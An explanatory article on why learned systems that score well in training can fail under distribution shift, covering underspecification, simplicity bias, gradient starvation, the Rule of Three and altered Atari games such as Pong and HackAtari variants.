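# Why learned systems that solve simple tasks can still behave unexpectedly outside their training conditions

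## What success on a simple task shows, and what it leaves open

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Engineers start with a general formula that has many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions, and run an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the program does well at some task. A program made this way is called a learned system. Familiar examples are spam filters, chatbots and face recognition on phones. Learned systems often score almost perfectly on simple tasks, but some of them then behave in ways their makers did not foresee when conditions change.

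### Training and testing

One way to train a program is with examples. Suppose a fruit packer wants a camera that tells ripe apples from unripe ones. Workers photograph several thousand apples and label each picture. The program guesses a label for a picture, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the guess was. The training procedure then shifts each of the program's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After many rounds, most of the guesses are right.

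The other method uses reward. The program acts and occasionally receives a number that scores how well it did. A program that moves through a simulated maze might get one point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Training makes the actions that came before a reward more likely next time, without anyone labeling the correct turn at each junction. Researchers call such a program an agent, and they call its rule for turning observations into actions its policy. The policy produces an action for every observation the agent could receive, including those it never received in training.

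A program could score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside at random before training begins and score the finished program on those. This is the held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the standard description. Write P for the distribution from which the training examples come, f for the trained program and ℓ for the loss. What developers want to be small is the risk, the average loss on a fresh case from P:

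R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with the input X and its right answer Y drawn from P.

Nobody can compute the program's average performance on P exactly, because nobody has all of P, but the held-out score estimates it. A good score amounts to a guarantee about average performance on future data from P. The program can still fail badly on a small group of cases within P, and the guarantee doesn't extend to data from outside P.

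Researchers test agents in a similar way. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training an agent on one set of environments, testing it on another, and using the difference in average reward between the two sets to measure how well it generalises. The survey adds that researchers have not agreed on the best measure.

### How conditions can change

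The training distribution is the range of situations a system is trained on and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in those situations, or in their frequencies, between training and use. A situation is out of distribution (OOD) if it is absent from training or too rare there to shape the system's behaviour.

A shift occurs when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y differs between training and use. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), a shift can change the distribution of inputs, P(X), the relation between inputs and answers, P(Y | X), or both.

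The simplest change is a new kind of input. The packer trained the apple camera in summer daylight, and in winter someone switches on yellowish lamps. What counts as ripe hasn't changed, but the pictures are unlike any in the training set.

The mix of inputs can also change even when every kind of input appeared in training. A program that reads X-rays might be trained at a general hospital where one patient in twenty is a child, then used at a children's hospital. Its good average score came almost entirely from adults, so poor performance on children would barely have lowered it. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying realistic shifts, calls this subpopulation shift and distinguishes it from cases where training and test data come from entirely different sources. For subpopulation shifts, it typically scores a program on its worst group, because the average can hide a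 weakness there.

In both examples, the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the inputs change. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls this covariate shift, the usual term.

In other cases, the right answer changes while the input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region in the United States. A program trained in one state to name the drink in a photograph will give the wrong answer for the same photograph in a state that uses a different name. The textbook calls this concept shift. Unlike with the apples and the X-rays, better generalisation would not help, because no rule that looks only at the photograph could be right in both states. The program also needs to know where it is. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection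 and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) notes that with images, the relation between inputs and right answers rarely changes while the inputs stay exactly the same. Real shifts often combine both kinds of change.

### Whether "out of distribution" is a matter of degree

The formal definition makes OOD sound like a yes-or-no property, though some examples are hard to classify that way. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise defining OOD data by a difference in distribution, and distinguish four kinds instead. They worry that researchers may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

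The maze agent trains on mazes that a program generates at random. If the same program generates one more maze after training, that maze is in distribution even though the agent has never seen it, because the definition depends on the source of the cases and not on the individual case. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common convention for cases where the settings change. Test settings within the limits of the training settings measure interpolation, settings outside them, such as a larger maze size, measure extrapolation, and an environment with several settings can mix the two. Under this convention, if training included only large mazes with many dead ends and small mazes with few, a large maze with few dead ends counts as interpolation, even though the agent has never encountered that combination.

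A known object in an unusual place raises the same difficulty. Suppose a program trained on a million pictures is shown a photograph of a kettle on a lawn. Its training pictures included kettles and lawns, but perhaps only three showed a kettle outdoors. Strictly, the training distribution contains the situation, but three pictures in a million have almost no effect on the adjustable numbers, which is why the definition above includes "too rarely to shape behaviour". There is no sharp threshold for what counts as too rare. Researchers can test for this difficulty by changing how they gather the pictures; D'Amour and colleagues cite ObjectNet, a collection of test photographs, as an example.

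One possible way to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation is geometric. Each input can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input, so a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of the training points is everything that lies between them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Inputs inside the hull would count as interpolation and those outside as extrapolation.

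Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the convex hull of the training data is useless as this boundary, because in high dimensions almost every new input falls outside it. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found a similar pattern in real images, using an image-recognition network whose internal activity consists of 512 numbers per picture. When they looked at only 10 of those numbers at a time, between 90% and 95% of the test images in three standard collections lay within the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less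 for the two collections of natural photographs.

These were ordinary held-out images, which networks usually classify well, so a network will not necessarily fail on an image just because it lies outside the convex hull of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise argues that when data has high intrinsic dimension, generalisation requires extrapolation even if the distribution has not shifted.

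Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been drawn in the wrong space. He trained small networks on two image collections, then used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each one's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, in some cases four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. This result should be read with care, because Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that popular methods of compressing data can make points appear to be inside the hull when they are not. They did not test Bonnasse-Gahot's method, but his is of the same kind.

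The dispute matters less than it seems to, because both sides agree that the hull has very little value as a warning sign. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a better one. In a 16-dimensional version of the compressed space, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted errors, and hull membership added little reliable information. The networks were likely to be right about a point outside the hull if it was near a training example, and points inside the hull but far from any example were at greater risk of error. I would not rely on the exact form of the result, because the networks were small, the tasks were easy, and one badly performing combination of network and data did not fit the pattern on some measures of distance.

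A system that has learned the right regularity can answer correctly even far from its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a small mathematical example, using training data from one stretch of a function that repeats at regular intervals. Of the test points far from that stretch, 56.3% are repeats of points inside it, so their values can be worked out from the training stretch once the repetition is known. A formula that included the repetition got them right to within rounding error. A group of six neural networks was off by 4.43 on average, although the function's values never exceed 1 in size. A detector based on distance would have flagged all of these points as unanswerable. How far a new case lies from training therefore depends partly on which regularities the system has learned.

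Being out of distribution is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on how one describes the situations. "In distribution" and "out of distribution" are still useful terms for the two ends of the scale. The soft-drink case doesn't belong on this scale, because the old answer is wrong no matter how familiar the photograph is.

### What a clean record licenses

If a system has a true failure rate of p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

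If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. This is strong evidence of competence, but it is also compatible with 300 failures in every million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, similarly reminded surgeons who reported series of operations without a death that an event may still happen even if it did not happen in the series.

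The derivation uses one number, p, for every trial and all later use. This is valid only if the trials are independent and later cases come from the same distribution. The second condition is more troublesome, but the first can also fail. For example, ten thousand consecutive frames of one video are far from ten thousand independent trials.

Suppose the apple camera fails on every apple with a leaf stuck to its skin. At the packer's shed, one apple in 100,000 has a leaf like this. A test on 10,000 apples then has about a 90% chance of including none of them, so the camera can pass without an error, and the bound of 0.03% is correct for that shed. At another shed, where leaves stick to one apple in twenty, the same camera fails 5% of the time, more than 160 times the bound. The bound doesn't apply there because it was calculated from a different mixture of apples. A longer test at the first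 shed would eventually have included an apple with a leaf, but if a condition never occurs at the test site, no number of trials there will reveal a fault that depends on it.

### The risk that remains

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Such measures include safer design, protective devices, training and supervision. According to the guide, every product carries some residual risk, and "safe" properly means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, rather than from all hazards.

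This vocabulary suits learned systems in two ways. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), in the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. A designer who tested the apple camera at one shed knows nothing about the leaves at another, but the packer there may. IADC Lexicon's *residual risk* reproduces wording from the international standard on information security, under which residual risk can contain unidentified risk. That includes, almost by definition, behaviour that nobody foresaw.

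The Rule of Three limits the probability of failure only under the tested conditions. It also does not account for severity, so a mislabelled apple and a missed tumour count the same. A test score alone is therefore not enough to estimate the remaining risk of a real system.

### From test results to new conditions

The case for caution about learned systems in new conditions rests on four premises:

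1. Training and testing constrain behaviour only where they sample.
2. Several different rules fit those samples.
3. Nothing guarantees that training arrives at the rule its makers intended.
4. Use goes beyond the samples.

Therefore good behaviour beyond the samples is not assured.

The form of the program, the starting values of its adjustable numbers and the size of the steps in training all help determine what a system will do outside its training conditions. But developers mostly choose these to make training run smoothly. D'Amour and colleagues found that such choices can affect behaviour in real use without changing held-out performance. An engineer who knows a true regularity, such as the repetition in the mathematical example, can build it into the program and so constrain behaviour far from the data. The extra assurance comes from the engineer's knowledge and is only as good as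 that knowledge.

Several rules can fit the same samples, just as x + y = 10 has many solutions and doesn't determine which one somebody had in mind. In machine learning, D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. If the training process responds only to performance on the training distribution, it cannot distinguish the intended rule from another that scores equally well. The system may therefore learn a different rule even when the intended one is among the candidates.

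Some systems are used only in the conditions they were tested in. A camera in a sealed box above a conveyor belt, with fixed lamps and one variety of apple, may for years record only the kinds of images its makers tested it on. The Rule of Three then also applies in use, as long as the lamps stay the same. A system exposed to the public, the weather or other software has no such protection from changing conditions.

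The argument concludes only that good behaviour in new conditions is not assured, meaning that nobody can deduce it from training and test results alone. The premises contain no probabilities, so they cannot show that failure is likely, and many unfamiliar inputs cause no trouble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) makes this point about monitoring software. Inputs that differ from the training data are not the same as inputs that the system gets wrong, so a monitor that is good at detecting the first kind can give a false impression of safety. The premises also leave open whether a failing system would do the task badly or do a different task well. Showing that failure is likely, or dangerous, requires evidence about how particular systems behave when their conditions change.

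## Why many different rules pass the same training

The case for caution relied on two assumptions, that several rules fit the same samples and that training may not produce the rule the developers intended. A small example shows that both can be true even in a simple case, and experiments on working systems show how often they are.

### Two cues that always agree

Suppose the workers who photographed the apples put every ripe apple on a green tray and every unripe one on a white tray. Each picture then has two yes/no cues, whether the skin is red and whether the tray is green. Four combinations of these cues are possible, but the training pictures contain only two, red skin on a green tray and pale skin on a white one. A rule that labels those two correctly can label each of the other two ripe or unripe, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules get a perfect score in training.

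| Call an apple ripe if | Red apple, white tray | Pale apple, green tray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| its skin is red | ripe | unripe |
| its tray is green | unripe | ripe |
| both hold | unripe | unripe |
| either holds | ripe | ripe |

The held-out test can't distinguish these rules, because its pictures show the same two combinations. The number of rules grows very quickly with more cues. If n yes/no cues always agree in training, the pictures cover 2 of the 2^n combinations, and 2^(2^n − 2) rules fit them perfectly. That is 64 rules for three cues and about a billion for five. Most of these rules are bizarre and no ordinary training procedure would find them, so the count overstates the practical problem. Still, something other than the examples has to determine which rule the system learns.

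Real cues seldom agree perfectly. If the workers put one apple in a hundred on the wrong tray, a rule based only on the tray still scores 99%, both in training and on the held-out test. A rule that uses the skin and makes no errors scores 100%, so learning it instead improves accuracy by only one percentage point.

An unwanted rule can even score higher than a good one. If skin colour is hard to judge from a photograph, so that the best colour rule reaches only 97%, the tray rule beats it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where a good rule scores just as well as the unwanted one. Their example of a structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, in which case a rule would have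 to use the ink to get the best possible score. Even a flawless training procedure would then learn the unwanted rule.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down at the edges of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores by getting the ball past the opponent. In the Atari version that researchers use, a built-in program controls the opponent, and an agent's score is its winning margin in a game to 21 points.

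In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of agent on this game for 20 million frames each. One was an ordinary neural network that receives the screen image. The other, called a SCoBot, receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and computes relations such as the distance between two objects. It then chooses its move with a decision tree, a readable sequence of threshold questions. Over three training runs, the ordinary network averaged 16.4 and the SCoBot 17.2, compared with a human player's reference score of 14.6.

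The SCoBot's decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation between them was 99.6%. Kendall's coefficient, a stricter measure that counts how often two moments rank in the same order on both heights, was 96.4%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle therefore usually lines up with the ball as well.

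The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible, though the opponent and the ball moved as before. An agent doesn't need to see the opponent to return the ball, but both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play, as did agents trained with a different learning method.

Nothing had revealed this in the ordinary network. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, had marked both paddles and the ball, as expected for sensible play. But these maps show only which parts of the screen influence the agent, not how it uses them. An agent that chases the opponent's paddle could produce much the same map as one that watches the paddle in order to aim past it.

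The researchers fixed the SCoBot simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects it receives and training again. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the ordinary game it averaged 17.5, against 17.2 for the agent that followed the paddle, a difference far smaller than the spread between runs. The original training had therefore settled on following the paddle even though a rule that used the ball could score just as well.

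The evidence is stronger for the SCoBot than for the ordinary network because the decision tree shows the SCoBot's rule directly. The hidden-opponent test shows that the network needed the paddle on the screen, but not exactly how it used it, and some of the network's collapse in performance may have come from the unfamiliar look of the image. Delfosse and colleagues compare the case to CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. As in CoinRun, the reward in Pong was correct, since the agents were rewarded for winning points and learned to win them.

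### Training the same system again

One game with a predictable opponent could be a curiosity. D'Amour and colleagues set out to show that the same ambiguity is common in practical machine learning, and one of their cleanest examples contains no neural network at all. A standard model of an epidemic has two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people I grows according to

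dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If that difference is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the early data equally well. But the model with the ten-day illness predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the model with the two-day illness predicts under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting happened to start.

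Nobody can write down the competing rules like this for neural networks, so the researchers looked for them by training a system several times with the same data, design and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, such as the starting values of the network's adjustable numbers. After confirming that the resulting systems did equally well on the held-out test, they gave the systems stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe one particular kind of behaviour.

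The image experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a standard network. Fifty networks that differed only in the random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on the held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The networks that did best on clean pictures did not reliably do best on damaged ones, so a developer who chose the network with the highest held-out score would have learned almost nothing about which network would work best with a bad camera.

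Accuracy varied less on ObjectNet, a stress test whose photographs show household objects in unusual positions and places. It averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. But two networks picked at random gave different answers on 51% of these pictures, compared with 24% on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of mistakes, since wrong answers can differ from each other. The researchers also found that the differences in accuracy were larger than randomly scattered errors would produce.

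The language experiment is closer to the two-cue example. BERT is a language model that developers first train on a large body of general text and then adjust, or fine-tune, for a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the general training five times and fine-tuned each result twenty times, which gave them 100 systems. One task was to decide whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair", the meaning shows that "she" is the mechanic. A system could also rely on a stereotype and be less likely to connect "she" than "he" with a mechanic. For each profession, the stress test measured how much a system's answer changed with the pronoun's gender. It then correlated that change with the percentage of the profession's workers in the United States who are women.

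All 100 systems scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary task, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing a random number mattered about as much as changing the type of system. Accuracy on the ordinary task was almost unrelated to reliance on gender (a rank correlation of 0.08), which means a system didn't need the stereotype to score well. Systems that shared the same general training tended to resemble each other, so part of the difference arose before fine-tuning.

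These experiments probably understate the ambiguity. A new seed samples a few of the rules that fit, starting from similar places, and says nothing about rules that this kind of training never reaches. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, try to define the whole quantity. Take H, the set of all rules that a network of a given design can express. Within it, find the largest subset H′ whose members all have an average loss below a small threshold on the training examples, also have one on the held-out examples, and give different answers from one another on out-of-distribution inputs. The degree of underspecification is then

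vol(H′) / vol(H),

the share of the space of possible rules that H′ takes up.

The definition includes the right conditions, but the last is too strict as written. It requires any two members of H′ to disagree on nearly every out-of-distribution input. Because the task has only two possible answers, at least two of any three rules must agree on each input, so H′ could never have more than two members. Among the four apple rules, for example, the skin rule and the tray rule disagree on both unseen combinations, but the skin rule and the "both" rule disagree on only one. Requiring disagreement on a noticeable share of inputs would avoid this problem. In practice, Teney and colleagues train several networks side by side, with a penalty that pushes each to rely on different parts of the input. They treat the number of accurate networks they can obtain as a sign of how ambiguous the task is.

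### What decides between the rules

Because many rules can earn the same training score, which one a network learns depends on how training proceeds. Networks change gradually and tend to learn simple regularities before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they could measure exactly how simple each cue was. A cue is simpler if fewer cuts along its range of values are needed to separate the two answers. One cut is enough if every "yes" case has a high value and every "no" case a low one, but four are needed if the answers alternate across five bands of values.

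In one experiment, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures with 100% accuracy. Their accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced the photographs at random, but fell to chance when they replaced the digits at random. The networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In artificial data with one simple cue and 249 complicated ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly, a network again used only the simple cue.

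This bias can lead a network to use a simple rule even when a more complicated one would be more accurate. Shah and colleagues made the simple cue imperfect, so that it could support at most 95% accuracy, and left several complicated cues that each allowed 100%. Six networks of different sizes still relied on the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on held-out data. Without the simple cue, networks of the same sizes learned the complicated ones and reached 100%. Accuracy on the training examples was above 98% in every case, so the networks that relied on the simple cue had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the better rule. Similarly, a few apples on the wrong trays don't necessarily teach a network to stop relying on the tray.

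Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers constructed these data sets with obvious features because they had no general definition of a "feature". Morwani and colleagues give a rigorous definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are far smaller than those in practical use.

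In a related mechanism, learning one cue can prevent a network from learning another. A network trained on yes/no questions usually has the loss −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. With this loss, each example pushes the network's output with strength 1 − p. At the start, p and the push are both about 0.5. If learning the tray cue raises p to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01, and only this push, fifty times weaker, remains to teach the network about skin colour. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this gradient starvation, because the technical term for the push is the gradient.

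In one experiment, researchers brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. Every training picture still showed whiskers, ears and muzzles, but brightness alone was enough to separate the two animals. The network classified test pictures perfectly when they had been altered in the same way. On unaltered test pictures its accuracy was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

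They also derived a bound for a simplified network. Suppose one cue appears in every example of a class, another appears in a fraction λ of them, and neither ever appears in the other class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Its confidence in an example that has only the rarer cue is then at most

1 / (1 + e^(−λ · ln((1−δ)/δ))).

With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, this comes to 72%. The network's confidence is 99.99% when the common cue is present but not much above undecided when only the rare one is, even though both cues always predict the correct answer. Here the network relies more on the frequent cue, which need not be the simpler one.

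*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account. One cue starves another if making the first stronger in the data weakens the trained network's response to the second. The proof that this happens covers very wide networks, two classes, and two cues that are entangled in the examples and unequal in strength. The paper also describes a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every example right by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and it will normally learn to follow the arrows. In this account, the problem is more that following the arrows removed the training pressure to learn chess than that the network learned to follow them.

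If this is right, a training method that keeps the push from fading should recover the neglected cue. The paper tests one that penalises large outputs and so stops the network from becoming very confident. The test used handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour matched the right answer in 80% to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test pictures, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The new network still used colour, since it did exactly as badly as the old one on blank coloured pictures. But it had also learned shape, and it usually followed shape when the two conflicted. The result is encouraging but overly favourable, because the researchers chose the settings using the test pictures. The test also isn't a pure case of starvation, because deliberate errors in the labels limited any shape rule to 75% accuracy, which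 made colour the better cue in training.

Simplicity bias helps on the held-out test even though it hurts after a shift, so it isn't a defect to remove. A network with millions of adjustable numbers could memorise its examples, and both groups who worked on gradient starvation suggest that ignoring weak cues is part of what prevents this. When training and use are alike, the dominant cue works in both, and the neglected ones may be mostly noise.

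Simplicity doesn't explain every case. In Pong, the height of the ball is no more complicated than the height of a paddle. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to rely on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen and is a less dependable signal. And if simplicity always determined which cue a network learns, the fifty image networks would have behaved alike. Most likely, networks consistently learn the same cue when it is much easier to learn than the others, while small accidents such as the seed determine which cue they learn when the difficulty is similar. In some experiments, researchers have tried to predict which cue a network will learn.

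### Whether more data removes the ambiguity

These are small networks trained on narrow data. Fewer rules may fit the broader data used to train a larger model, but only if that data includes the missing combinations of cues. In the apple example, one ripe apple on a white tray rules out the tray rule and the rule that requires both cues. One unripe apple on a green tray rules out the "either" rule, so only the skin rule still fits all the pictures. A million more pictures with the original pairings of apples and trays would have ruled out none of these rules.

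D'Amour and colleagues offer evidence for both sides of this dispute. Besides the fifty ResNet-50s, they tested thirty copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a much larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The larger network and broader training data helped a great deal. BiT's accuracy on pixelated pictures was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and its accuracy on ObjectNet was 52.0%, double that of the smaller network. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 51% for two ResNet-50s.

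The copies still differed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on held-out photographs and 1.9 points on pictures with badly reduced contrast. All thirty had started from the same large-scale training, and only the final adjustment to ImageNet varied. Repeating the large-scale training could well have produced a wider spread, as it did with BERT.

Making a model larger without broadening its training may not keep it from relying on accidental cues. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work by Sagawa and colleagues in which larger models relied more heavily on such cues when they carried a stronger signal than the intended ones. Broad earlier training does not fully prevent the problem either. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the bias toward simple features appears even in networks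 that start from a pre-trained model able to represent complicated ones. The paper suggests that such a model represents simple features many times over, so the last stage of training, which combines all the features, gives the simple ones too much weight.

All of these results date from 2022 or earlier. The largest models have since trained on far more, and more varied, material, and experiments on BiT and BERT don't measure how much ambiguity remains in these newer models. They do show that broader training data can reduce the problem substantially without eliminating it, for reasons that don't depend on the model's size.

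One reason is that training data can contain exceptions to a pattern and ordinary training can still make poor use of them. *Gradient Starvation* includes a test on telling blond hair from dark in 162,000 photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, but 1,387 pictures showed blond men. A network with ordinary training scored 94.6% overall but 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. Training on the same photographs with the penalty on large outputs raised the worst-group score to 83.2% and lowered the overall score by three points. A method that was told which group each picture belonged to reached 87.8% on its worst group.

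Knowing where the data came from can also help. The coloured digits came in two batches, and colour matched the answer in 90% of one and 80% of the other. Two methods that compare batches and favour cues that hold equally well in both scored 67% and 69% on the test pictures. Shuffling the batches together removes the evidence that the colour cue is unstable.

Some cues stay correlated in any data that developers could collect by observation alone. In ordinary Pong, the program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the paddle would predict the ball's position just as well after another billion frames. Delfosse and colleagues had to alter the game to separate the two. More data doesn't solve the problem of the ink marks either. If the marks carry information that the rest of the photograph lacks, a larger sample of marked photographs only strengthens the evidence that they are useful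 for prediction. The solution is to photograph lesions before anyone draws on them.

Training data may not show which cues developers want a system to use, and Teney and colleagues argue that this knowledge can't emerge from scaling up data and models alone. They note that a system that names birds should use shape and ignore the background, whereas for traffic signs it could be sensible to put colour before shape. If two cues agree throughout the data, the data is equally consistent with a preference for either. The developers then have to specify the preference themselves, through examples chosen to separate the cues or through the design of the system.

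## Loss of skill when a simple task is altered

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the difference between them shows only after conditions change. The system may then have a capability failure, which means it does the task badly or not at all. This is different from a failure in which the system stays skilful but pursues something its makers did not intend. Researchers look for capability failures by slightly altering a task that a system has nearly mastered. Much of this work uses video games, photographs and simulated robot arms.

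### Atari games made easier

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets agents play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Researchers usually train an agent on one of these games and then score it on the same game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the games after training. The original source code is proprietary, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game ran, such as those that set a boxer's colour or a car's speed. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variants of over 33 games. They designed most of them to be easier than the original, or at least no harder.

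When an agent scores lower on a harder version of a game, the cause is ambiguous. The agent may have relied on a shortcut, a rule that succeeds in training by using a cue that merely accompanies what matters, as when Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle. Or the new version may demand more skill, in which case a good human player's score would fall too. Making the game easier rules out the second explanation. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. A player who has learned to dodge moving cars should do at least as well when all the cars have stopped.

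This only works if the variants are easier, so the researchers also tested people. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant of it for 15. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the method and 134 in its results. According to an appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 is probably right.

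The agents had far more practice. Most of them trained for 200 million frames, which is over 900 hours of play at 60 frames per second. They then played the originals and the variants with no further training.

To compare games that use different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of a player who presses buttons at random. Let O be a player's score on the original and V the score on the variant, and let O_r and V_r be the random player's scores on each. The change in performance is

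((V − V_r) − (O − O_r)) / |O − O_r|.

A change of −100% means the player does no better than random on the variant. In Freeway with stopped cars, people increased from 17.7 crossings to 35.8, a change of about +99%. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, dropped from 31 crossings to 7.6, a change of about −77%.

People improved on 13 of the 15 variants in the study and did worse on the other two. One, in Bank Heist, adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also gives a larger reward for each robbery, so it isn't obviously a simplification. The other gives Ms. Pac-Man a new maze. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or had settled on a safe route that the new maze lacked.

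IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other deep agents, was the most robust of them. It lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 variants, and the other deep agents lost more. Judging by the published scores, Bowling appears to be one of the ten. IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 there, but this counts as a loss because random play scores 90 on that variant.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
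| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

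Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, a change so small that a player might not notice it, cut the score of DQN, an older learning method, from 4,173 points to 475.

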